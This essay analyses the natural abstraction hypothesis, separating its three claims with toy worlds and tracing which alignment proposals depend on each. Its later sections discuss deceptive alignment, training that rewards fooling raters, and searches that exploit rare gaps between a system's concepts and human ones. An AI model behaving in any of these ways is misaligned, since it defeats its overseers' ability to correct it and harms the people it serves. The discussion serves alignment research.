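| Networks trained on children's video | Labels and photographers | A child's gaze, in rooms full of human artefacts |
| Monkeys | Language | Similar eyes and a shared ancestry |
| AlphaZero | Human games and commentary | The rules and aim of a human game |
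| Models of atoms and molecules | Everyday photographs and text | Scientists chose the materials and the quantities to predict |

The last row refers to some of the models that Edamadaka and colleagues studied. These are the furthest from everyday human data, which also means there are few everyday concepts to look for in them. Park's map of cities had a summary known in advance, but its world contained only the positions of cities. A better test might use a simulated world with solid objects, liquids and weather, and a learner that senses it by something like sonar. If that learner formed a concept of a puddle, the concept could not have come from humans.

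## Can one claim be true while another is false?

The three claims aren't independent as Wentworth worded them in 2021. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, human-compatibility is the claim that "these summaries" are the abstractions people use, and convergence is the claim that many learners use "approximately-the-same summaries". Both refer to the low-dimensional summaries in the abstractability claim, so neither can be true if no such summaries exist.

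Strictly, abstractability requires most physical systems to have small summaries, while human-compatibility and convergence require only that some do. If only a third of systems had them, abstractability would be false, but people and machines could still build all their concepts from that third. Leaving this possibility aside, the wording of the claims allows five outcomes. In one, all three claims are false. In the other four, abstractability is true and each of the other two claims is either true or false.

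The two-point version in the same post ties the claims together more closely. Its second point is that "these abstractions" are natural, and the first point has already identified the summaries with human concepts. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from December 2021, lists three claims but words convergence in the same way. Read literally, this wording makes convergence presuppose human-compatibility too. Even if aliens and machines shared all their summaries, the claim would fail if humans used different ones. Wentworth probably didn't intend this, and his own three-claim version avoids it.

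Statements of the convergence claim can also easily leave out summaries. Wentworth wrote in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a summary slide from his Topos Institute talk, that many architectures "converge to approximately the same abstract concepts". Someone who read only those words could take two networks with the same concepts as confirmation, even if those concepts did not summarise information relevant far away.

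### The claims without "these summaries"

To find out which claims can come apart, we have to state each one so that it doesn't depend on another.

- Abstractability stays the same: most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries of their far-away information.
- Human-compatibility becomes the claim that people's everyday concepts keep nearly all the far-away information about the things they describe, however many variables that takes.
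- Convergence becomes mere agreement: a wide variety of learners share concepts, whatever those concepts contain.

The restated claims are weaker than the originals. Someone who memorised the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas would satisfy the new version of human-compatibility, because a complete description leaves nothing out. The original version also requires the concepts to be small, and the original convergence claim requires the shared concepts to be low-dimensional summaries, in addition to agreement.

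### Must people converge if other learners do?

Convergence, in its original form, implies human-compatibility only if people are among the learners that converge, and "a wide variety" permits exceptions. If 990 of 1,000 designs of learner used the world's summaries, that would be a wide variety, yet people could be among the other ten. This is why *Natural Abstractions* needs a separate claim, 1d, to include people among the learners that converge.

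Even if people belong to that class, convergence could be true while human-compatibility is false, for two reasons. First, human-compatibility is about everyday thought, and people may use a summary only at work, as physicists do with the energy of a gas. Second, people could use every summary and still have mostly unnatural concepts. If they used all 1,000 of a world's summaries but also had 9,000 concepts that summarised nothing, they would have converged fully with other learners, but only 10% of their concepts would be natural, whereas Wentworth claims that most are.

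Human-compatibility gives even less support to convergence, because people are only one kind of learner. Even if human concepts summarise the world well, a machine could perform adequately with different ones.

If people and machines share all their concepts, the two claims are either both true or both false, depending on whether those concepts are small summaries. Evidence that networks share human concepts therefore suggests that the claims are true or false together, but it doesn't show which.

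### Eight worlds on a chain

Each of the three claims can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. If we can describe a possible world for each combination, none of the restated claims follows from the others. The worlds below add learners to the 100-bit chain. They are illustrations, and nobody has proposed that our world is like any of them.

"Far away" means 20 steps along the chain. In the noisy version, only the copied bit still carries much information at that distance, so a one-bit summary is enough. In the noiseless version, all 100 bits arrive intact and no smaller summary exists. A learner's concept is whatever function of the starting row it stores. People are one kind of learner, and the others are machines of many designs.

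| Small summary? | Do people's concepts keep the far-away information? | Do many kinds of learner agree? | A world where this holds | 2021 claims true there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Noisy chain. People and machines all track the copied bit. | All three |
| Yes | Yes | No | Noisy chain. People track the copied bit. Each machine design tracks a different noisy bit, because its task is to predict that bit one step ahead. | Abstractability and human-compatibility |
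| Yes | No | Yes | Noisy chain. Machines track the copied bit. People sort rows into "lucky" and "unlucky", as custom requires. | Abstractability and convergence |
| Yes | No | No | Noisy chain. People sort rows by luck, and each machine design tracks a different noisy bit. | Abstractability |
| No | Yes | Yes | Noiseless chain. People and machines all memorise the whole row. | None |
| No | Yes | No | Noiseless chain. People memorise the whole row. Each machine design can sense only one bit, and the bit differs between designs. | None |
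| No | No | Yes | Noiseless chain. People and machines all have the same one-bit sensor. | None |
| No | No | No | Noiseless chain. Every kind of learner, including people, can sense only one bit, and the bit differs between kinds. | None |

In the world with identical sensors, complete agreement does not depend on abstractability. Suppose every sensor reads bit 40. People would have a word for it, children would learn the word from an example or two, and researchers would find the same concept inside every machine. But bit 40 is only 1% of the information that reaches the far end. The other 99 bits last just as long, and the learners cannot detect them.

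In the world with lucky rows, people use a category that no one else does. Suppose people customarily call a row lucky if its first two noisy bits match. A lucky row is still lucky one step later 82% of the time, so the category has some use nearby. Twenty steps later the figure is 50.007%, hardly better than a coin toss. People keep the category because their parents taught it to them, much as they keep star signs.

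Metres and yards are the same summary in different units by the standard used for the gas, because one multiplication converts between them. This weakens a commenter's suggestion under *Abstractions are not Natural* that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre isn't, since other cultures measured in yards, cubits or stadia. Luck is a clearer example of a customary concept because no such conversion turns it into the copied bit.

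A custom can also stop being arbitrary once people act on it, as happened with justice. If people painted a mark beside every lucky row, and the chain copied the mark exactly, luck would become a second surviving bit. Machines predicting the far end would have to track it. People would then have one of the two surviving bits without learning anything new about the row.

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a position similar to the one where people track the copied bit and machines don't. It suggests that defenders of the hypothesis could keep the claim that the universe has an objective set of abstractions but drop the claim that most learners reach it. For instance, general relativity may be the correct way to think about gravity, but an agent might not care about gravity, might live before anyone has developed the mathematics, or might have goals for which Newton's theory is enough.

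The post also suggests a theorem that would close the gap by showing that an agent can do no better than acting at random unless its goal is expressed in terms of the natural abstractions. Judging by the chain, such a theorem would probably hold only for goals that are far enough away. A machine predicting a noisy bit 20 steps ahead can be right only 50.6% of the time, whatever it stores, which is barely better than chance. But a machine predicting one step ahead can be right 90% of the time without any help from the copied bit.

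Each row of the table gives answers only for the restated claims, and other worlds can fit the same row. Suppose that on the noisy chain people track the copied bit, while the machines all track the same noisy bit. A small summary exists, people's concepts keep the far-away information, and many kinds of learner agree, so the answers are the same as in the top row. But convergence is false, because the machines agree on the noisy bit instead of the copied one.

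### Two surviving bits, three concepts

Learners can also hold the same information in different concepts, a case not covered in the table. Suppose the chain copies two independent fair bits, x and y, and the rest is noise. One learner stores x and y, while another stores x and d, where d is 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they are the same.

| x | y | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
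| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each learner can work out the other's record, because y is 1 exactly when x and d differ. Both records contain two bits and keep all the far-away information. But you can't infer anything about y from d alone. For example, in the two cases where d is 1, y is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

By the standard of easy translation, these learners have the same summary and have converged, but if we count concepts, they share only one of two. Both standards are reasonable, so anyone who claims that learners use "approximately the same" abstractions needs to specify which one they mean.

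The choice affects what researchers would find inside the learners. If each learner used one number per stored bit, the CKA between them would be 0.5, even though both hold the same information. A researcher looking for y in the second learner might try the usual simple formula, which checks whether a weighted sum of x and d passes a threshold. The best such formula gets y right in three of the four cases. The researcher might conclude that the learner stores only approximate information about y, when in fact x and d together determine y exactly.

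The translation theorem of 2025 doesn't settle the question either. The pairs (x, y) and (x, d) are both natural latents for two distant rows, so the theorem guarantees that each learner can translate the other's whole record. But it doesn't apply to y alone, which isn't a natural latent because x would still connect the two rows. *Natural Abstractions* similarly criticizes the earlier mathematics for defining all of the redundant information at once without dividing it into separate abstractions.

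Four equally likely states can be split into two pairs in exactly three ways, which correspond to x, y and d. Any two of these splits identify the state, so the information itself gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

When readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued over a version of this problem, one pointed out that whether things form a cluster depends on which features you use to measure similarity. For example, two colours can be close together when described by their red, green and blue components but far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. On this view, natural clusters require a natural set of features, and nobody has shown that there is one.

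Another reader replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid choosing a set of features. This reader generated dots from two separate clumps, then bent and stretched the space until no clumps were visible. The best short description of the dots still involves two sources, and you can still guess fairly well which source each dot came from. So a concept can remain useful even when the features used to describe the data change drastically.

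The reply works for that example because there is only one hidden distinction to recover. With x and y, the same method would recover the four states but not a preferred way of splitting them. Because the method doesn't depend on any particular set of features, it helps us identify the information that learners share, but this also makes it harder to predict which concepts they will divide that information into.

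Wentworth's appeal to locality may help choose between the pairs. If the chain carries x in one place and y in another, then d has no single location, and x and y look more natural. But by the same argument, x and d would look more natural if the chain carried those two in separate places. If the learners received the state as one of four musical notes, locality wouldn't favour any pair. The learners' goals might still favour one, since a learner whose reward depended on the two bits matching would find d more convenient than y.

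### Sharks, dolphins and squid

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), Jan Kulveit proposes that learners often reach the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments. He presents this as a less ambitious alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and one more likely to be true.

His model is convergent evolution, in which unrelated organisms develop similar features. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have very similar bodies, although their ancestors looked quite different. All three needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the same shape suited them because of the physics of water. Kulveit had used the comparison in an earlier post, which traces dolphins back to *Pakicetus*, a four-legged mammal.

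Convergence of this kind depends on what the organisms already have in common. The shark's shape requires a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine, and their bodies are nothing like a shark's. Biologists call this dependence *contingency*. Kulveit thinks abstractions are contingent in the same way and that the interesting work is finding out what each one depends on.

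He expects some abstractions to be very widespread, because every physical system uses resources to compute and therefore benefits from compression. The idea of a body in space, for example, should appear in animal brains, human brains, vision networks and even video compression programs.

He expects aliens to share more of our concepts the more they have in common with us. Any aliens that live under the same physics should discover arithmetic, geometry, causes and approximate objects. If they also live at about our scale and in similar surroundings, they should have categories resembling our solid objects, liquids, containers, tools and even markets. He would expect them to have the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

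This prediction doesn't clearly separate Kulveit's view from Wentworth's, because Wentworth's reply about snow implies that aliens who had never visited the Earth would have no concept of an apple either. The two views differ more over a capable alien with unfamiliar senses and aims that does come here. Wentworth expects it to sort fruit into categories in one of a limited number of ways. Kulveit allows that its concept might match ours on ordinary apples but differ in other cases, as an image classifier's does when someone alters a picture.

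A reader suggested that systems share more representations when their environment is less varied. The reader expected systems trained on chess to share many representations, because there are few ways to make sense of a chessboard. In a strategy game such as *Age of Empires*, where players can combine things in many more ways, what a system learns may depend more on the order in which it learns things.

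In terms of the eight worlds, Kulveit accepts agreement but leaves abstractability open. He grants that the world sometimes has stable, low-dimensional summaries, and he thinks the theorems on natural latents identify one important source of agreement. But he thinks most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits his weaker claim equally well. Similar learners could agree because the world has such summaries, as on the noisy chain, or because the learners are alike, as in the world of identical sensors.

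### Are the pressures universal?

One commenter found this distinction less clear than Kulveit did. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory sparingly, apply to practically every learner. If learners agree only because of pressures that they all face, it is hard to see how their agreement could be anything but a response to the world. Another commenter made the same point about wings, arguing that they evolved several times because physical laws allow flight only under certain conditions, so the repeated evolution and the laws are two aspects of one phenomenon.

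The chain lets us check this reply. Suppose five learners of different designs can each keep one bit, chosen to predict as much as possible of the row 20 steps ahead. On the noisy chain, all five will choose the copied bit, because the others are almost useless at that distance. On the noiseless chain, all 100 bits are equally useful, so if the learners chose independently and at random, the chance of all five choosing the same one would be 1 in 100⁴, or one in 100 million. Agreement among these five would therefore be very strong evidence that the world has a small summary.

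If all five have the same one-bit sensor, they will agree on either chain, so their agreement is no evidence about which chain they are on. A shared design can have the same effect. If all five read the row from left to right and stop when their memory is full, they will all store the first bit.

The commenter is therefore right that agreement produced only by universal pressures would be evidence about the world. But that condition is hard to meet, and Kulveit argues that real learners have much more in common than those pressures. He agrees that the pressure to compress is close to universal. He and the commenter disagree about how much of the agreement researchers observe comes from that pressure, and how much comes from similar designs, senses and data.

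*An Ontology of Representations*, another LessWrong post, argues that data accounts for much of the convergence among networks, because they are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world seen through human instruments. It compares the natural abstraction hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories are getting closer to the truth about a world that exists independently of us. In both cases, the disputed step is the inference from agreement among observers to the structure of what they observe.

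The post accepts that networks often develop similar edge detectors, but it compares this agreement to calculators agreeing on the value of pi, because detecting edges is close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image. It finds much less evidence that networks agree on high-level concepts such as dogs. Researchers may also overestimate agreement because they tend to notice tidy features that look familiar. Some units in vision networks respond to a mixture of cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and such mixtures differ between networks.

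A defender could answer that networks will converge once they learn from every kind of data together. The post argues that even a collection of photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments built on human theories. This is a good reason not to treat more data as a neutral sample of the world, but a less persuasive reason to expect that different instruments would reveal different summaries. The temperature of a gas, for example, doesn't depend on who built the thermometer.

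A commenter on the post reported experiments with a system trained to learn which things occur close together in time. When the collection of text was small enough to memorise, the system reached 97% accuracy in training, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. When the same design was given a collection too large to memorise, its accuracy was only 42.75%, but its concepts gave coherent results on novels it had never seen. This fits the argument that a learner needs pressure to represent its data compactly before it will form general concepts.

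The commenter also found that shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, and that the method worked on gene activity data as well as on text. On one measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.902 and a simpler method scored 0.534. The commenter took these results as evidence against the idea that shared training data explains everything. The shuffling test shows that the system used the order of events, but people decide that order in a novel, so the test can't distinguish the structure of the world from the structure of human writing. The gene data is more relevant because nobody wrote it. But the comment describes these results only briefly, and they would be strong evidence only with a full account of the method.

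### Telling the eight worlds apart

Researchers in our world can't see which chain they live on, so they have only the kinds of evidence described in earlier sections. They can use each kind to tell some of the eight worlds apart, but not all of them.

| Evidence | Worlds it can separate | Worlds it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of far-away information | Those with a small summary from those without | Those with the same chain and different learners |
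| How quickly people learn words | None, because people agree with one another in all eight | All eight |
| Comparisons among machines | Those where machines share concepts from those where they don't | Those where machines share a summary and those where they share a sensor |
| Comparisons of machines with people | Those where people share the machines' concepts from those where they don't | Those where everyone tracks the copied bit and those where everyone has the same sensor |

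The last limitation matters most, because comparing learners can't distinguish a world where all three of the 2021 claims are true from one where all three are false. The claims are true if everyone tracks the copied bit and false if everyone has the same one-bit sensor on a noiseless chain, but in both worlds every machine and every person shares one bit. Only the world where everyone memorises the row would give a different result, because they would share 100 bits. Maria Brbić, who helped to correct the network comparisons for chance, describes a related worry in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, where she says her team kept asking "what did the similarity scores actually mean?"

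A mismatch between people and machines is also ambiguous, because a comparison shows only that the two groups differ. Machines may have found the summary while people follow a custom, or people may have found it while the machines share some noisy detail.

One reader of Kulveit's post proposed a stricter test of agreement: train one learner on another's answers and see whether both extend them to new cases in the same way. Suppose the first learner labels rows by the copied bit, and the copied bit equals bit 2 in every training example. The second learner could match every label by using either bit, so new rows in which the two bits differ would show which one it had learned. This test would expose superficial agreement, but a second learner with the same sensor as the first would still pass.

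Letting the learners choose what to observe could also distinguish a shared summary from a shared sensor. On the noisy chain, learners trying to predict the far end would still converge on the copied bit, but on the noiseless chain their choices would differ. Park came closest to this test by giving networks different tasks about the same cities, but the networks all received the same type of input, and Park had built a small summary into their world.

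The other test is to measure what the shared concept leaves out. On the noisy chain, someone who knows the copied bit knows almost everything that can be known about the row 20 steps ahead. In the world of identical sensors, someone who knows bit 40 is still missing 99 bits. An experimenter would need an instrument that the learners lack, and would have to check whether the extra detail was still useful far away. The patterns that fool image classifiers are real information that human concepts leave out, but nobody has shown that they predict anything beyond the photograph.

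## Which alignment arguments need which claim?

Wentworth studies abstraction because he hopes it will help people align AI systems. Several arguments connect abstraction to alignment, and most require much less than the full hypothesis. Some work if a single network agrees with people about a single concept, whatever the reason. Others concern systems that nobody has built yet, so they also require a reason to expect the agreement to hold in those systems.

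### Wanting an oak to live

Suppose a woman wants the oak in her garden to live. The tree gains and loses atoms every day, and an enormous number of arrangements of atoms would satisfy her. *Natural Abstractions* argues that people mostly care about high-level things like this, such as their families or their status, so to say exactly what someone wants, you first have to say what those things are.

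Simulating physics in more detail doesn't help locate human values. In *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 post, Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains everything about the trees, but it doesn't mark which molecules belong to a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a crowd would likewise contain the people's values without marking them. He concludes that the hard part is pointing to the thing you mean, because even a perfect predictor needn't have it in a form you can find.

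A theory of abstraction would solve this problem if three premises hold:

1. People's values concern high-level things.
2. Those things are summaries of far-away information.
3. The theory can pick out the one summary that a person has in mind.

The second premise is human-compatibility, but only for the concepts that people's values involve. It also requires that oaks and families have small summaries, though most physical systems need not. It doesn't require convergence, because a definition of "oak" would be just as good if no machine ever learned the concept.

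If human-compatibility is false for "family", the theory will define something that only resembles a family, and a system that uses this definition to protect families will protect the wrong thing. The third premise, which isn't one of the three claims, is the least secure. The existing mathematics can identify the information in a pair of surviving bits, but it doesn't determine how to divide that information into concepts.

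### Reading a network's concepts

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. *Alignment By Default* mentions networks in which the concept of a tree corresponds to one neuron, or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons. Someone might hope to find the concept of "harm" or "lying" in the same way and monitor it while the system runs.

For this method to work, the network must have the concept, store it in an accessible form and use it in its decisions, and the researcher must recognise it. The method doesn't depend on far-away information. Agreement between the network and people is enough, even if the network copied the concept from human writing. The method could therefore still work on current language models even if abstractability and human-compatibility were both false.

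The claims matter more when researchers expect their tools to work on later systems. Agreement that comes from human data may weaken once a system learns mostly from its own experiments, but convergence would be a reason to expect the agreement to last.

In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Callum McDougall discusses a curve, drawn by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that plots how interpretable models are against how capable they are. The simplest models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Near human ability, the concepts become recognisable again, and beyond it they may become unfamiliar. McDougall takes any rise in the middle of the curve as some support for the hypothesis. Only a very strong version predicts no later fall, and he thinks that version is unlikely,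 at least for tasks where people know little.

Wentworth expects that people can learn most of the unfamiliar concepts, except those used by systems with enough hardware for concepts that can't fit in a human brain. AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* therefore overstates the implication when it suggests that, if the hypothesis is true, a very powerful AI will think only in concepts humans can understand.

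Developers could also reward a network during training for using concepts that people can understand. McDougall thinks a small reward might be enough if human concepts are natural. If they aren't, the network may learn to score well on tests of understandability while the concepts it actually uses remain hard to understand.

### Retargeting a search

A capable AI system might contain a general search procedure that takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it, much as a navigation app uses the same method to find a route to any address. Researchers could then find the system's own concept of, say, "what the user intends" and set it as the goal. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". In his June 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gives it as an example of a technique his hopes might depend on.

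The proposal needs four things to be true:

1. Training produces a general search procedure with a replaceable goal.
2. The system's concept of the intended goal matches the human one.
3. Researchers can find both the procedure and the concept.
4. The match holds even for the unusual plans that a powerful search will consider.

The second condition again requires only agreement about one concept in one system. The fourth is much harder to meet. A researcher who misreads a concept in 1% of cases can still learn a lot about a network, but a search may end up in exactly those cases. Convergence on the same summaries would give some reason to expect the match to hold in unfamiliar cases, and abstractability and human-compatibility matter here only because they support that reason. If all three claims are false, the method might still work for familiar tasks.

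The first condition could fail even if the whole hypothesis is true. A commenter on the 2024 post observed that an AI system's goals don't have to exist as an explicit object within a single pass through the network. If a goal emerges only over many steps, there may be no single place to insert a new goal.

Wentworth considers such methods because he doesn't expect ordinary training to point a system reliably at any goal its builders choose. So he disagrees with people who think training will usually work, and he doesn't regard shared concepts as sufficient for alignment.

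### Alignment by default

Training might still work by luck. *Alignment By Default* takes its title from a scenario in which developers first train a network only to predict, and it forms a simple internal representation of human values because this helps it predict people. They then train a second system on imperfect data about what people want, and let it use the first network. The second system can do well by consulting the representation of human values, so it learns to pursue those values.

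The data has to be good enough to lead the system to human values, but too poor for it to work out how people produced the data. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions. Suppose people's ratings match what they want in 900 cases out of 1,000. If the other 100 ratings are random mistakes, no concept will predict the ratings better than the concept of what people want. But if 80 of them are cases where a confident tone fooled the raters, a system with the concept of "what raters approve of" can predict 980 of the ratings correctly, and training will favour that concept.

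A commenter thought the second outcome more likely, because a good predictor of people will have concepts for what various groups say about values as well as for the values themselves. Any of the concepts for what groups say might fit the ratings better than the values do.

Simplicity can also lead training to the wrong concept. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies a theory of how learning systems choose between internal models, which predicts that they sometimes prefer a simpler model to a more accurate one. In its usual approximate form, the theory favours the model with the lowest value of

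n × (average error) + λ × ln n,

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the model's complexity. Suppose an accurate model of human values has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 100, while a crude one has an error of 0.51 and a λ of 20. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 5,921 and 5,284, so the crude model wins. With a million, they are about 501,400 and 510,300, and the accurate model wins. The pressure towards simple concepts, which is supposed to make learners converge, could therefore give a system a dangerously simple version of what people want.

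This argument requires more of the hypothesis than the others do, because human values themselves must be a natural abstraction that predictors learn. If the network learned about values from human writing, agreement could be enough without convergence. If neither holds, the second system has no representation of human values to use and will probably pursue whatever predicts the ratings.

Even if the method worked at first, Wentworth doesn't think it would stay reliable as AI improves. The first aligned system would therefore have to help align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was aligned. He thinks a system with a basically correct model of human values could help align its successors without making the errors worse in each generation. A commenter doubted that training, which starts from random weights and uses noisy data, could produce anything better than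 a rough match to human values.

### Values and the things they are about

Wentworth has put numbers on several of these steps.

| When | What he estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A broad class of systems trained to predict will have a simple representation of human values | About 70% |
| 2020 | If they do, further training will produce a system that pursues those values | 10–20% |
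| 2020 | Alignment by default works in the short term | About 10% |
| 2020 | It works in the long term | Perhaps half that |
| 2021 | The hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions | At least 85% |
| 2024 | Yudkowsky is basically right that AI systems will have alien concepts | Perhaps 10–20% |

The 2020 figures are consistent, since 70% of 10–20% is 7–14%. The 2021 figure comes from Wentworth's correction of McDougall, who had reported the 70% as the chance that predictors would represent human values. Wentworth replied that he believed it had referred to the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, together with the hypothesis. He now gave that combination at least 85% and was less certain about values "in their own right".

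McDougall had read the 2020 post correctly, because it attaches the 70% to human values. The correction probably reflects a change in Wentworth's view. In the post, he had compared values to the branching patterns of trees, arguing that "tree" and "human" are natural abstractions and that branching patterns and values are parts of the information they contain. By 2021 he was less sure, and he named the differences in values between distant cultures as the main kind of argument that made him think human values are *not* a natural abstraction.

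McDougall illustrates the distinction with liberty. People can share the concept and still disagree about why liberty matters or how much of it to give up for something else. The same is true of more ordinary concepts. Two town councillors may have identical concepts of a wood and a house, yet one would clear a hectare of wood for 10 houses and the other only for 100. Even if a machine shares both concepts with them, those concepts don't determine how many houses would justify clearing the hectare.

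Defining what the councillors care about therefore requires only the inputs to be natural, while alignment by default also requires the exchange rate to be natural. A predictor might well learn the exchange rate. One commenter argued that people behave enough like goal-seekers that any efficient model of them will represent their goals explicitly. But the model would then contain two exchange rates, one for each councillor, and someone would still have to decide which one the system should follow.

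Wentworth doesn't seem to have published a new figure for any of this in 2025 or 2026. He restated the argument about the gas in 2025, but it concerns physical quantities and gives little support to any claim about values.

### Easy to learn and easy to fake

Training can give a system the wrong goal in more than one way. The system may end up with a rough approximation of the intended goal, which works in training and fails later. Or it may have a different goal altogether, understand what its trainers want, and behave well until it no longer has to. Researchers call the second case *deceptive alignment*.

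McDougall pointed out that a system is less likely to learn a rough version of a natural goal, because many learners form the same concept of it. But a natural goal may make deception more likely, because a deceptive system needs an accurate concept of what its trainers want, and a natural concept is easier to acquire. In an earlier exchange under *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth made the first argument, and a commenter replied that the system would first learn the goal as a fact about the world, and that deception is one of the simplest ways to use that fact.

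Both halves require only that the system's concept of the goal agree with the human one. The optimistic half also requires training to make that concept the system's own aim, while the pessimistic half requires the system to have a different aim and a reason to hide it. Shared concepts alone therefore don't determine which will happen.

One of McDougall's readers thought that a natural goal should reduce deception, because a system with the right goal has no reason to deceive its trainers. Whether it does so depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose a natural goal lowers the chance that a system learns the wrong goal from 50% to 20%, but doubles the chance that a system with the wrong goal deceives its trainers, from 40% to 80%. The overall risk of deception then falls from 20% to 16%. If the chance of a wrong goal falls only to 30%, the overall risk rises to 24%.

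Some plans would be easier if convergence were false. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) suggests that people might want a system whose concepts include only fundamental physics, so that it can't easily model human psychology and manipulate anyone. The middle version of convergence makes this difficult, because a capable system could acquire psychological concepts as soon as they became useful.

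Another commenter went further and argued that a system with completely alien concepts would be nearly harmless for a long time. It couldn't learn from our science books, so it would have to rediscover physics by slow experiment, and it would be bad at manipulating people. This is a fair point about a total mismatch, but a partial mismatch is more worrying, because a system could share our concepts of electrons, locks and money and still lack our concept of consent.

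### Yudkowsky's alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI system is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a 2024 post, Wentworth guessed that their disagreement on this point alone explains most of the difference between their expectations.

The post considers what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into a system's own. Developers couldn't give the system human values or get it to follow instructions as people intended them. Interpretability would produce only rough correlations. The system might care about keeping "humans" around, but in its own sense of the word, and replace us with something that fits that sense and needs fewer resources. A possible exception is *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it, if that concept were natural enough for an alien mind to have. If such a world also had agents far more powerful than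 people, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. In a version he considers more realistic, a translation exists but is very long, so developers would need great precision to install it.

This pessimistic argument would fail if powerful systems shared our concepts for any reason, including having learned them from us.

Yudkowsky's reply was milder than his 2022 statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because electrons are part of the natural world that any predictor has to deal with. He expects more differences in concepts related to actions, and the largest differences in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, a machine that never experiences effort might have no concept corresponding to "easy to understand", though he wouldn't be too surprised if it did. He regards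 corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective.

Wentworth agreed that many human values refer to the person who holds them. People care about whether they are happy or in pain, and about having some control over their own future, whereas a robot that only wanted less blue in the universe would hardly need to refer to itself. Several readers were less convinced that this is an obstacle. One thought that people could study an intelligent alien and learn what it finds easy to understand, even if they didn't find the same things easy themselves.

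That answer seems right but incomplete. What people find easy is a fact about people, who are part of an AI system's environment, and a system that writes school textbooks has to predict what they will find easy. But it would learn the concept only by observing which lessons succeed, and might get it wrong for lessons unlike any that people have tried. Yudkowsky's objection therefore does little to weaken the argument for reading concepts about the physical world. It does more to weaken the arguments for retargeting and alignment by default, which need the system to be right about human values in new situations.

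He also doubts that current methods can make a system aim at what a short translation describes, even if one exists, and said that this probably accounts for more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree much about this, since he doesn't expect current methods to do it either.

### One exception in a hundred

Two concepts can agree in almost every case anyone has checked and still lead to very different results when a system tries hard to satisfy one of them. Suppose a machine's concept of a good plan matches ours for 99% of plans, but it gives the other 1% higher scores than any ordinary plan, and people would find the results of those plans terrible. A machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan would then choose one of the terrible ones.

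A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of these exceptions. If the machine considers 10 random plans and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance is almost 10%, because an exception will score highest if there is one among the 10. With 100 plans the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99%. The machine's concept is the same in every case, and it would still score 99% on a test of ordinary plans.

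A commenter on *Alignment By Default* had this in mind when discussing how a network might represent human values. In the training data, human values may occur together with smiles, dopamine and reward-button presses. A system that maximised smiles instead of human values could fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Adversarial examples show the same weakness on a small scale, since someone has to search for pictures that a network and a person classify differently.

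If natural abstractions are discrete, with gaps between them, a machine's concept is unlikely to be a close but faulty copy of ours. That would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because a natural abstraction keeps what survives ordinary noise, and deliberate action can use what it leaves out. In the *spin echo*, which the physicist Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950, the magnetic nuclei in a sample drift out of step until their combined signal disappears. Any simple summary would describe them as disordered, but a well-timed radio pulse brings the signal back because the order remains in the detail that the summary left out.

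While people review an AI system's plans, they can reject the ones they recognise as conflicting with their judgement, so the system still has to match it. Once they stop reviewing plans and let the system decide, it relies on its own approximation of their judgement, and it will tend to choose plans where the two differ. Agreement on everyday decisions is therefore weak evidence about what the system will do when it can search freely for plans.

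To limit this risk, Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisers*, systems that choose at random from the top fraction of a set of ordinary plans instead of taking the very best one. If the machine picks from the top tenth, the exceptions can make up at most 10% of its choices. That is still far too high for a decision that could kill people, but it doesn't approach certainty as the machine considers more plans.

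How closely a system's concepts have to match ours also depends on what else restrains the system. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes an approach in which developers control a system's options as well as its motivations. A system with few options has fewer chances to find a plan on which its concepts and ours diverge.

### Is abstraction the main bottleneck?

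According to *Natural Abstractions*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has argued that the programme doesn't focus on the most important bottlenecks in alignment.

His account of the brain suggests why someone might think so. In that account, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, the brain has two main parts. A learning part can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired steering part sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. If AI systems are similar, shared concepts belong to the learning part. Even if all three claims were true, a system could then have every human concept while its steering part rewarded it for something harmful.

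In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth defends the opposite priority. He looks for obstacles that appear on many routes to alignment, and says understanding abstraction is one of them. This argument has some merit, because anyone who wants to reward honesty has to specify honesty, whichever part of the system delivers the reward.

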